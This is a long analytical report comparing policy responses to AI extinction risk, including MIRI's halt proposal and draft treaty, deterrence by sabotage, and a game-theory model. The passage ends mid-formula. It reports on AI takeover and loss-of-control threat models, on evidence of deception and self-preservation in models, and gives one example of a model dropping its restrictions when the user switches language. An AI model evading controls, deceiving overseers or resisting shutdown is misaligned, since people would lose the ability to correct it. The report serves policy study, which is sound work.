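# How arguments about AI extinction risk compare policy options

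## The options and what a comparison between them needs

Researchers who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone disagree about what governments and companies should do. Their proposals range from an international ban on more capable systems to faster safety work inside the companies that build them. Most of these researchers worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

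People with much the same fear of AI reach different conclusions about what to do. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all at about 50% and called for an immediate pause, meaning a temporary stop to building more capable AI. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, one of the companies building such systems. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, as Scribner (2026) reported in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. Hubinger was working at Anthropic when he gave that estimate, while a colleague had just resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).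 *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another from seeking a monopoly on the technology.

The outcome most of these people fear is loss of control, in which AI systems with unintended goals permanently take power from humans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of this, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that AI progress will not stop at the human level, because machines are faster than brains and easier to enlarge and redesign. In its view, a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, and one with the wrong goals would be lethal. MIRI believes that present methods will very probably produce the wrong goals, since nobody has solved alignment, the task of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers or users intend.

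Others doubt one or more of these steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists three conditions for loss of control: AI must have the capabilities to undermine human control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Some sceptics expect AI never to acquire the capabilities, and others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Experiments have not settled the matter. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of traits such as deception and self-preservation and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The studies covered models released up to mid-2025, mostly in artificial settings. The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and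 can't be converted into a percentage, so the percentages in policy arguments come from judgement, and they vary. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median respondent gave about a 5% chance to an outcome like human extinction, according to the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, which ran the survey. That is a tenth of Irving's figure.

### The families of options

A **halt** is an international ban on more capable AI, lasting until safety is established or indefinitely. It need not stop all work on AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher wrote for MIRI, describes a long moratorium that still allows narrow systems in biology and medicine, and permits more activities as understanding improves. Enforcement would rely largely on controlling compute, meaning the specialised chips, and the time on them, that developers use to train and run models.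 Inspectors could track existing chips, or governments could stop the production of new ones. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) covers both measures, along with bans on research into more efficient algorithms and surveillance of the researchers who might do it. A production stop works best if the hardware needed for dangerous AI does not exist yet, which becomes less likely with every year of chip-making. The standard objection is that states have strong incentives to develop AI for strategic advantage, and *AI governance needs a theory of victory* points to how rarely they have managed coordination on this scale.

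A **verified slowdown** is an international deal that lets AI advance slowly, under inspections of chips and research. Its supporters hope to keep some of the benefits of progress and to learn from each step before the next. Scribner reported that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed a call for governments to set up a coordinated framework for slowing risky jumps in capability. A slowdown needs much of the same inspection system as a halt, but more AI work continues, so inspectors have more to sort into permitted and prohibited.

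**Domestic regulation** covers what one country can require of its own developers without other countries' agreement, such as tests before release, security rules or the power to withdraw a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and one of them later returned in limited form with added safeguards. By September, according to Scribner, the country still had no mandatory national framework. The White House ran a voluntary scheme that could give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. The main worry in Washington is that domestic rules would give China an advantage.

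**Deterrence between states** means that a government trying to build an AI that would give it power over all others can expect its rivals to disable the project, first by cyberattack and perhaps by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Critics dispute how much it would achieve and how safe it is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts deterrence among the promising alternatives to a race, but argues that the threat would probably slow AI without stopping it for good. To keep the threat credible, a state might also have to consider firing missiles at a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

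**Technical safety research without a slowdown** aims to make AI systems safe without limiting the pace of development. Some of this work aims at alignment, and some aims at containment, in which developers restrict a model's access to files, code and the internet, or require a human to approve certain actions. The main attraction is that any company can start immediately. But customers want agents with more access, and more capable models are better at getting around restrictions. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in July 2026 (UN) that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in capabilities.

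The last option is the **default path**, in which no new policy is adopted. It is the baseline for all the others, but it is hard to describe because governments and companies react to events. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the Barnett and Scher paper, the situation in April 2026 resembles a "light-touch" regime in which governments leave the key decisions to AI companies. But MIRI also expects governments to step in more as AI gains military and economic importance. OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily halted some development in 2026 over safety concerns and resumed it once new safeguards were in place. If an analyst leaves such reactions out of the baseline, every policy compared with it will look better than it is.

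### Combining options

Most of these options are compatible. MIRI wants a halt, but it advises a world that is not ready for one to build an "off switch" first, the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous AI projects everywhere. Governments could agree to build this without agreeing that a halt is necessary, and the monitoring involved would also help against terrorism. Safety research could continue during a halt, and gaining time for that research is a major reason MIRI wants one. Deterrence and treaties can also support each other, because a state that can inspect its rival's data centres has less reason to bomb them on suspicion alone.

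Pursuing one option can also undermine another. If a campaign for a global halt produces only a national one, the developers that obey may be the more careful ones, which would let less careful rivals catch up. Every pause faces this prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if all slow down but a company that stops alone risks falling behind. Sabotage between great powers could damage the relations on which a treaty depends. The order of events also matters. MIRI thinks a halt is much more likely to end in lasting authoritarian rule if it follows a national race for superintelligence, because by then one party may have an overwhelming advantage over the rest.

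### The quantities and a simple formula

Five quantities recur in comparisons of this kind, although few authors state them all:

- the risk on the default path;
- the conditional risk, which is the chance of catastrophe if a given policy is in fact carried out;
- the adoption probability, the chance that the policy is carried out at all;
- the policy's own costs and dangers, from lost medical progress to war;
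- its effect on the prospects of other options.

The first four fit into a short formula. Let $r_0$ be the risk on the default path and $r_1$ the conditional risk under the policy. If the policy has adoption probability $p$, the overall risk is $p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0$. Effort that raises $p$ by a small amount $\Delta p$ lowers the overall risk by $\Delta p$ times the difference between the two risks. Subtract the costs $c$, expressed in the same unit, and the gain from pushing the policy is

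$$G = \Delta p\,(r_0 - r_1) - c$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the default path carries a 50% risk of extinction and a halt would cut that to 10%. A campaign that makes a halt 1 percentage point more likely reduces the expected risk by 0.01 × 40, or 0.4 percentage points. Suppose also that the same money and people could instead finance research that is certain to cut the risk from 50% to 49%, a reduction of 1 point. Leaving costs aside, the research is the better option, even though a halt would reduce the risk much more if it happened. The campaign would have to raise the chance of a halt by 2.5 points to match the research.

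Two people can agree on every risk in the example and still recommend different options because they disagree about what a campaign can achieve. The recommendation also depends on the risk estimates, so someone who thinks research would cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point should prefer the campaign, even if it is unlikely to succeed.

The term that matters is $\Delta p$, the probability of adoption that effort *adds*, which is easy to confuse with the probability of adoption itself. Effort may substantially raise a policy's chance of adoption from 3%, but a policy already at 95% has almost no room to improve. People often respond to proposals for a halt by saying "It will never happen." Taken literally, this makes $\Delta p$ zero, so effort would be pointless. But if they mean only that a halt is unlikely, they still have to show that effort would not change the odds.

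A different objection is that the policy would itself be dangerous. In her 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose separates this objection from doubts about adoption. She argues that a global pause that achieves its advocates' goals is unlikely ever to happen, and that it would do net harm even if it did, because the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. Whether the second claim is true does not depend on the odds of a treaty.

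How much the second claim matters depends on the risk on the default path. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a halt brings a 5-point risk of permanent tyranny, which we count as equal to extinction. If the halt cuts extinction risk from 50% to 10%, the total risk under the halt is 15%, and the halt still looks much better than doing nothing. If the default risk is instead 5%, the survey median, and the halt again removes four fifths of it, extinction risk falls to 1%, but the total is 6%, which is worse than doing nothing. The dispute about how likely extinction is therefore changes the ranking in this case. It would not change the ranking of two policies that each removed a fixed share of the risk and had no downsides, because a lower default risk would shrink both gains in proportion.

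A comparison has to state which catastrophes it counts. MIRI judges its options by four: loss of control, misuse, war and authoritarian lock-in. Counting only loss of control makes deterrence look safer than it is, because it leaves out the risk of war. Dangers that arise only if a policy is adopted belong in $r_1$, or in a cost multiplied by $\Delta p$. Campaigners spend money and political goodwill whether they win or lose, so both belong in $c$.

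### What the formula leaves out

The example assumed that the options took equal effort. A real comparison must also account for the resources each gain requires. If the research in the example needed ten times the resources of the campaign, it would yield only 0.1 points for the resources with which the campaign yields 0.4, and the campaign would rank higher.

The formula also leaves out the harm a failed campaign can do. Suppose a halt has a 10% chance of adoption and the overall risk is 46%. A campaign that raises the chance to 11% should bring the risk down to 45.6%. But suppose the campaign also leads careful developers to slow down alone, which raises the risk without a halt from 50% to 50.5%. The overall risk is then just over 46%, so the gain is cancelled. Good side effects should be counted too. A campaign that falls short of a treaty may still leave behind the inspectors and chip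 registers that a later government needs.

Another gap is that adoption and risk are not independent. MIRI mentions a "warning shot", an AI disaster short of extinction, as one way a pause might begin. After such a disaster, governments would probably regulate AI more strictly even without a treaty, so the default path could be safer than average and a halt would prevent less. The default path could equally be more dangerous than average if the disaster showed that alignment was going badly. The comparison needs the values of $r_0$ and $r_1$ in the situations where the extra effort changes the decision, and averages over all possible futures may be poor estimates of them.

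The formula also leaves out dates. A pause that ends before alignment is solved may only postpone the catastrophe, but a comparison that only covers outcomes up to 2035 would count it as a success. Delay also means that people go without AI's benefits for longer. Timing affects how well the options would work, too. MIRI regards control of chips as promising now, while a few suppliers dominate, but much less so if the supply chain spreads before governments act.

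The last difficulty is with the inputs. Irving says the 50% figure is not precise and offers it as a sign that basic questions about AI remain open. Irving does not expect anyone to resolve these questions until it is too late to change course. If that is right, anyone who uses the formula must enter numbers on which informed people differ by a factor of ten, and also needs a rule for making decisions when probabilities are disputed.

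## The case for a global halt: MIRI's ratings, book and draft treaty

In 2025 MIRI staff published three works that argue for a global halt. A research paper in May compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and ranked a halt first. A popular book in September argued that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. A draft agreement in November set out what a halt would require of the United States, China and other countries.

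### Four scenarios and their ratings

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher compare the off switch and halt with three alternatives: light regulation close to today's, a regime in which states keep each other's AI weak by threatening sabotage, and a US national project. In the national project, the US government takes charge of AI development, keeps the technology from China and terrorists, and races to build superintelligence. If that worked, and if the superintelligence did what its makers intended, the US could shut down competing projects and dictate terms to other countries. Barnett and Scher, who consider this plan reckless, took it from accounts by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of such a project, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

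They rate each scenario on four catastrophes:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The halt does at least as well as every rival in every column, and better than all of them on loss of control and war. Decision theorists call this dominance. The halt ranks first whatever weights a reader gives the four catastrophes, so nobody has to decide whether a world war is worse than a lasting dictatorship. The weights affect only the order of the other options. For example, sabotage does better than light-touch on loss of control and misuse but worse on war, so their order depends on how heavily a reader weighs war against the other two risks.

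The argument therefore depends entirely on the ratings. Barnett and Scher describe these as their own analysis, based mainly on the general descriptions of the scenarios. They attached no probabilities and used no outside raters. They wrote for MIRI's Technical Governance Team rather than MIRI as a whole, although MIRI endorsed the conclusion in its April 2026 summary and called a global halt the only sufficient response.

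The halt's lead in the table is hard to overturn because the scale has only three steps, and the halt already has the best rating, low, for loss of control, misuse and war. Another option could beat it only on lock-in. If the halt deserved a high rating there, as Belrose's warning about global tyranny implies, light-touch would do better on that risk, and readers would have to decide how much weight to give each risk. The paper's table rates the halt's lock-in risk as mid, though MIRI's 2026 summary calls it "relatively low" if countries build the off switch together.

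The more serious problems are in what the four columns omit. Barnett and Scher list three drawbacks of a halt but don't rate them: it is difficult to implement, it delays the benefits of AI, and it is "not a complete strategy". They also list "easy to implement" as an advantage of Light-touch without rating it. In terms of the formula above, the table estimates conditional risk but leaves out adoption probability and most drawbacks. With a fifth column for ease of adoption, the halt would no longer dominate.

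The incompleteness also affects the loss-of-control column. A national project is rated high because it ends in superintelligence. A halt postpones superintelligence, and Barnett and Scher leave open how development would resume, mentioning a single international project modeled on the physics laboratory CERN as one possibility. A fair comparison would add the risk from the later attempt to build superintelligence and the risk that the halt collapses before anyone is ready. Decades of research would presumably make the attempt safer, but the "low" rating depends on how much safer.

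Finally, the halt dominates only the other scenarios MIRI rated. The four scenarios do not include a verified slowdown, and several of MIRI's critics prefer something like that.

### The assumptions behind the ratings

In an appendix to the paper, Barnett and Scher list the assumptions that would change their plans if they proved badly wrong. The most important are that countries can agree on a long halt and enforce it. Other assumptions support particular ratings. Barnett and Scher assume that alignment is hard, so they rate the risk of losing control as high in both the national project and the light-touch world. They assume that defences will often fail against AI-assisted attacks, especially with biological weapons, so they expect widespread misuse if companies release powerful models freely. They also assume that China would notice an American race for superintelligence and might threaten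 war.

They also assume that nobody wins such a race. If superintelligence will be misaligned whoever builds it, a Chinese one is about as bad as an American one, and the usual argument for racing fails. Readers who think alignment is easy will reject this assumption, but the halt would still dominate in the table if they were right. The national project's risk of losing control would fall to low, the same as the halt's, and the halt would keep its advantage on war and lock-in. The unrated drawbacks would matter more, though, because going years without the benefits of AI is a greater loss when AI is less dangerous.

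In one appendix entry, Barnett and Scher come close to asking where extra effort helps most. They say they focus on the halt because of how likely the scenarios are and how far work on each would reduce risk. They are less interested in improving the other scenarios because they do not expect this to reduce risk substantially. They give no numbers for either judgement, so a reader cannot tell how unlikely a halt would have to be before they changed their minds.

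Martin and colleagues' earlier *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), which Barnett and Scher count among the work most similar to their own, had less uniform results. It compared a global moratorium with regulated international development and with a race led by the US and its allies, varying the difficulty of alignment and the time left before AI could do any remote worker's job. Martin and colleagues considered all three strategies feasible but thought the moratorium would be the hardest to achieve. Regulated development did best when alignment was easy and there was plenty of time. The race became more attractive if alignment was fairly easy and such AI was less than five years away. The moratorium came first if alignment was very hard, unless such AI was decades away, and it also became more attractive when time was extremely short. Barnett and Scher's ratings cover only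 the cases where alignment is hard and dangerous AI is years or a few decades away.

### The book's argument

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, is the best-known argument that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would cause human extinction.

Their colleague Rob Bensinger restated the core of the argument in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train an AI until it succeeds at its tasks rather than writing its goals. This tends to produce a mind with many conflicting drives that happen to balance out during training but can fall out of balance in new circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced a species that invented contraception. When an AI misbehaves, developers usually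 suppress the symptom because they have little insight into the cause. Bensinger gives the example of a model that respects its restrictions until the user switches to Portuguese. Developers would get no second attempt with a superintelligence, so their method would have to work on a system more capable than any they could test safely.

The book proposes making it illegal everywhere for companies to keep developing AI as they have been. It suggests that international monitoring might begin at sites with more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, to check what the owners use them for. Some readers mistook this for a ban on owning more than eight chips. The book's website offers *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with a warning that its writers are not policymakers or experts in international law.

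### What the draft agreement would prohibit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) expands that treaty into a more detailed text of fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join, and a technical body would adjust the rules as the field changed.

The central rule limits the size of training runs, measured by the number of arithmetic operations they use (FLOP). The agreement would ban any run above $10^{24}$ FLOP, and any further training above $10^{23}$ FLOP for models that exist when it takes effect. Developers could train between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP if they reported their code and data in advance, used only methods from an approved list, and obtained written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs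 would need no permission. The upper limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3, a model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars or safety tests.

Inspectors would enforce this mainly through the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared and monitored facility. This limit fits the training rules, because 16 H100s running at half capacity take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and about two years to reach $10^{24}$. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and could use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing. They could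 also require slow connections between chips, which would allow finished models to run but make new ones hard to train. If inspectors could not verify a facility, its owner would have to switch it off.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. They calculate that a hidden cluster of 100 H100s could reach the banned level in about four months. They set that level below the point at which they expected danger from 2025 algorithms, so one such violation would not necessarily be catastrophic, but the margin shrinks as algorithms improve.

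Surprise inspections under the draft treaty need the unanimous approval of a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by relying on each country's spies and by promising asylum to whistleblowers. A veto would itself arouse suspicion, but that would be weak grounds for further action.

If sanctions and diplomacy fail, or if there is no time for them, the draft agreement authorises cyberattacks and military strikes on facilities used to develop superintelligence. Its members promise not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept its weapons programme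 despite sanctions. This weakens the case for the halt's "low" rating for war. A halt includes the threat of sabotage as a last resort, so it avoids the dangers of sabotage only as long as no powerful state tests that threat.

### Why its authors reject a milder agreement

A five-year pause would be less burdensome than a halt of several decades, and Scher and colleagues accept that it might reduce risk substantially compared with the current race. They object that nobody knows how long alignment will take, and that an agreement designed for a long halt can end early if the problem turns out to be easier. They would also want time to deal with mass unemployment and concentrated power. A critic commenting on *New report*, the post that announced the draft, pointed out that this blurs two claims. It is easy to accept that the world *might* need decades, but that supports preparing for a long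 halt more than committing to one.

Scher and colleagues argue more firmly that limits on compute alone would not be enough. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. To provide the same protection, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven by itself, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Some future approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

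They therefore conclude that a halt must also restrict research. The agreement would prohibit or control work on more powerful general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and training methods that could evade inspection. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to make this monitoring plausible. They call restrictions on research controversial and "normally a bad idea", and they admit that a handful of people working on ordinary computers would be hard to detect.

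The argument for the research ban is persuasive if the aim is to hold AI at a fixed level for decades. It is much weaker for a short pause, during which algorithms might improve by a factor of ten or thirty and inspectors could lower the thresholds to match. The cases for a long halt and for a research ban therefore depend on each other, and both assume that alignment will take a long time.

The same critic argued that the ban would also slow alignment research, which benefits from experiments on capable models, plenty of compute and AI research assistants. A defender of the draft replied that safety researchers could ask the international body for extra compute. That might work for a few large government projects, but it is less reassuring for the small teams and speculative ideas that a new field depends on.

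### What near-certainty does to the ranking

Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism about known safety techniques is a reason to pursue a global halt even if one is very unlikely to happen. If those techniques are hopelessly inadequate, extinction is nearly certain by default, and milder measures built on them achieve almost nothing. Only a halt would then substantially reduce the risk.

An example with invented numbers shows which part of this belief matters. Suppose a halt would remove nine tenths of the default risk, and a campaign would make a halt 1 percentage point more likely. The same resources could instead pay for milder measures, such as safety research and better testing, that would certainly go ahead. The table gives the risk reduction in percentage points.

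| Default risk | Campaign for a halt | Milder measures that remove a thousandth of the risk | Milder measures that remove a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.855 | 0.095 | 9.5 |
| 30% | 0.27 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1 |

In every row, whether the default risk is 95% or 10%, the campaign wins if milder measures remove only a thousandth of the risk and loses if they remove a tenth. The ranking therefore depends on the share of the risk that milder measures can remove. People who think doom is nearly certain usually also think that milder measures would remove little of the risk, since they tend to be so pessimistic because they expect known techniques to fail. But these are separate claims, and evidence that the risk is high is not necessarily evidence that only a halt can reduce it.

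The level of default risk does matter once the halt has dangers of its own, such as the 5-point risk of permanent tyranny in the earlier example. After subtracting those 5 points, the halt's net benefit is 80.5 points at a default risk of 95%, 22 at 30% and 4 at 10%.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, so their case does not depend on extinction being nearly certain. They point out that nuclear regulators already insist on strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly. This is a strong argument for governments to do much more than they do now, but it does not show that they should choose a halt. In the lowest row of the example, a halt still leaves a 1% risk, which would also fail the nuclear standard. And a government that cannot get a halt still has good reason to prefer a 5% risk to a 10%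 one. To justify a halt, Scher and colleagues also need their claim that nothing milder would do enough.

### Reviewers who accept the risk and reject the halt

The philosopher Will MacAskill disputed that claim. In his review of the book, he called its proposal extremely unlikely to happen and possibly harmful if governments implemented it badly, because stopping the leading developers would give others time to catch up. He also thought it distracted from measures people could take now. In the comments under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he called the risk of AI takeover high but not extremely high, "e.g. 1%-40%", and put his own estimate between 1% and 10%. He recommends many technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow AI progress when AI begins to accelerate its own development.

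MacAskill also fears that the campaign for a halt does damage even if it fails. He recalls a potential donor who took AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The donor equated AI safety with stopping AI, considered that impossible, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guesses that an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was partly responsible. This is one anecdote, and its cause is a guess, but it describes a real way the campaign could do harm, by reducing support for other options.

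Bensinger replied that MacAskill's optimism depended on several contested premises, and that even someone 90% confident in all of them together would be accepting a 10% chance of ruin, odds at which nobody would let their family board a plane. Bensinger added that compute monitoring preserves the option to stop later, which should appeal to people who doubt that a halt will ever be necessary.

Much of this did not apply to MacAskill, because Bensinger had wrongly taken him to oppose government intervention in general. MacAskill answered that he supports compute monitoring and wants society to have the option of slowing down. Bensinger accepted the correction and said that agreement on such points mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20–50% or higher. So the case for an off switch does not require near-certainty. The two still disagree about what should happen now. MacAskill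 leans towards thinking that faster progress now would be mildly good, partly because society would start taking AI seriously sooner. He also still saw no case for believing that only a global moratorium makes a meaningful difference. He wrote that someone could logically hold that the risk is 10% and that only a moratorium would reduce it, but that he knows nobody who does.

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, is sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence built with today's techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025) he argues that it may arrive in a very different world, after researchers have spent years working with powerful AIs and seeing them misbehave. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires that none of this will change the outcome, and Shlegeris finds almost no argument for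 that in the book. He expects many opportunities to reduce risk along the way, so he prefers incremental measures.

Bensinger answers that gradual progress would help no more than having ten years instead of one would have helped an alchemist make gold. This comparison assumes that the field lacks the basic understanding it would need to use the extra time, which is the point in dispute. Scher and colleagues make a better argument about plans to have AI do the alignment research. Early systems may be unable to solve the problem, and systems that are capable enough may already be too dangerous to trust. If so, there is no stage at which AI is both capable enough to help and safe enough to use. But if there is such a stage, even a short one, a total halt gives up some of the best available help. Neither side has shown whether it exists, which is a problem for the claim that only a halt can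 work.

One supporter of a verified slowdown, commenting on *New report*, expected large gains from years or decades of extra time, but thought that only someone who believes "the very strong version" of the claim that current plans are doomed should give up a slowdown in favour of a halt. The commenter also doubted that such a regime would last, because it often broke down in war games. A defender of the halt replied that the two plans hardly differ at first, and that a halt is a slowdown plus two or three further steps.

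In its May 2026 summary of the agreement, MIRI describes a path to adoption that begins with national chip registers, some exchange of information, and a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The US and China would then warn each other of major training runs, jointly test inspection methods, and only later negotiate binding limits. MIRI does not estimate how likely they are to get that far, but says that political will often seems absent until a crisis or a surge of public support creates it. Supporters of a slowdown could back nearly all of these steps. They would disagree with MIRI only once inspectors were in place and governments had to decide whether to let any more capable AI be built.

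## Deterrence, monopoly or moratorium: what states would choose

MIRI's proposal depends on the United States and China keeping an agreement for decades, even if breaking it might give one of them lasting power over the other. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, expects that states would cheat on a moratorium and favours relying on the threat of sabotage instead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), uses game theory to argue that stopping could be in each state's own interest. Both works judge an option by its stability, meaning whether each party would keep to it given what the others do.

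### The strategies that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject

A hands-off strategy would let companies develop AI without mandatory tests, sell chips to anyone and publish their models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object that terrorists would get the same tools, including help with biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. A policy of doing nothing is easy to keep, so this objection has little to do with stability.

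*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a voluntary moratorium would be unstable, whether it began now or once tests revealed a dangerous capability such as expert hacking. Armed forces want those capabilities, and without inspections each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work.

The monopoly strategy is the US national project that MIRI also rejects. Rivals would not wait to see how it turned out, because an American superintelligence would threaten them whether or not the US kept control of it. Hendrycks (2025) adds in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* that rivals could easily find the data centres, that many researchers at American companies have family in rival countries, and that protecting the project from a superpower's spies would slow it down.

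### How mutual sabotage would work

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states watch each other's AI projects, mostly by spying. If one state seems to be heading for superintelligence, the others might begin by secretly degrading its training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and in desperate circumstances threaten targets unrelated to AI. Every government can foresee this, so none tries to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors.

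To maintain this balance, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments tell each other which steps would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying the sites in ways that alarm their rivals. Governments should also find ways to show what the sites are doing, so that nobody attacks a chatbot service by mistake. Perhaps an AI could inspect the code and report only whether it complies. If humanity eventually attempts a recursion, they want it to happen slowly and under joint supervision. MAIM is therefore a route to something like a verified slowdown that starts with threats instead of a treaty.

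They wrote that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. In an op-ed, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they said only that they expect it to become the default. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, separates this forecast from the recommendation and divides it into three premises:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone builds superintelligence (70%).
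- If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If both hold, the US backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. They are one person's judgements, but they show how a forecast can be unlikely overall even when each step is plausible.

### Objections and replies

A government can sabotage an AI project in time only if it can see how far the project has got. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), points out that counting chips and data centres reveals little about improvements in algorithms. China's DeepSeek built its R1 model for much less than American companies were spending, and its release in January 2025 surprised senior US officials. A government that watches the wrong signs could miss a breakthrough, or attack a rival that was only building a national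 cloud service. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the deterrence plan is circular, because states would use the threat of attack to obtain inspections, but without inspections they would not know when to carry out the threat.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a recursion would probably need months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that a threat doesn't need an exact trigger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But an attack on a power grid is sudden and obvious, whereas a country can automate AI research gradually, without any single month's progress looking like a reason for war.

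The second major objection concerns escalation. Mazarr, of the research institute RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after an attack, so striking first gained nothing, whereas MAIM depends on striking first. Mazarr and two colleagues warned that it could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

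Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself, and that agreed steps of escalation would make them more manageable. Whether this defence works depends on what governments would do otherwise. If fear would lead them to start a preventive war, rules for limited sabotage are an improvement. But Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, and sees no sign that the US or China is contemplating such a war. If he is right, a public policy of threatening data centres would add a new danger.

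Developers might also protect or disperse their chips. MIRI points out that a company can restart a sabotaged training run from a saved copy, and that hardware spread across many operators would be hard to attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's essay describes, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them. A commenter on Hendrycks's post expected any country serious about winning to put its chips deep underground.

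Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. They add that fortifying them would take time and money away from research and reveal hostile intentions. This is persuasive as long as frontier AI needs huge, conspicuous sites. But Mazarr advises the US to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to attack it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. If governments followed this advice, MAIM would lose its targets.

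### A model in which states choose to stop

Roussel and colleagues consider two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all). If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states get $-C$.

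A winner that raced avoids this catastrophe with probability $s = 0.85$, so racing carries a 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues base that figure loosely on expert surveys. A winner that paused runs no risk. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

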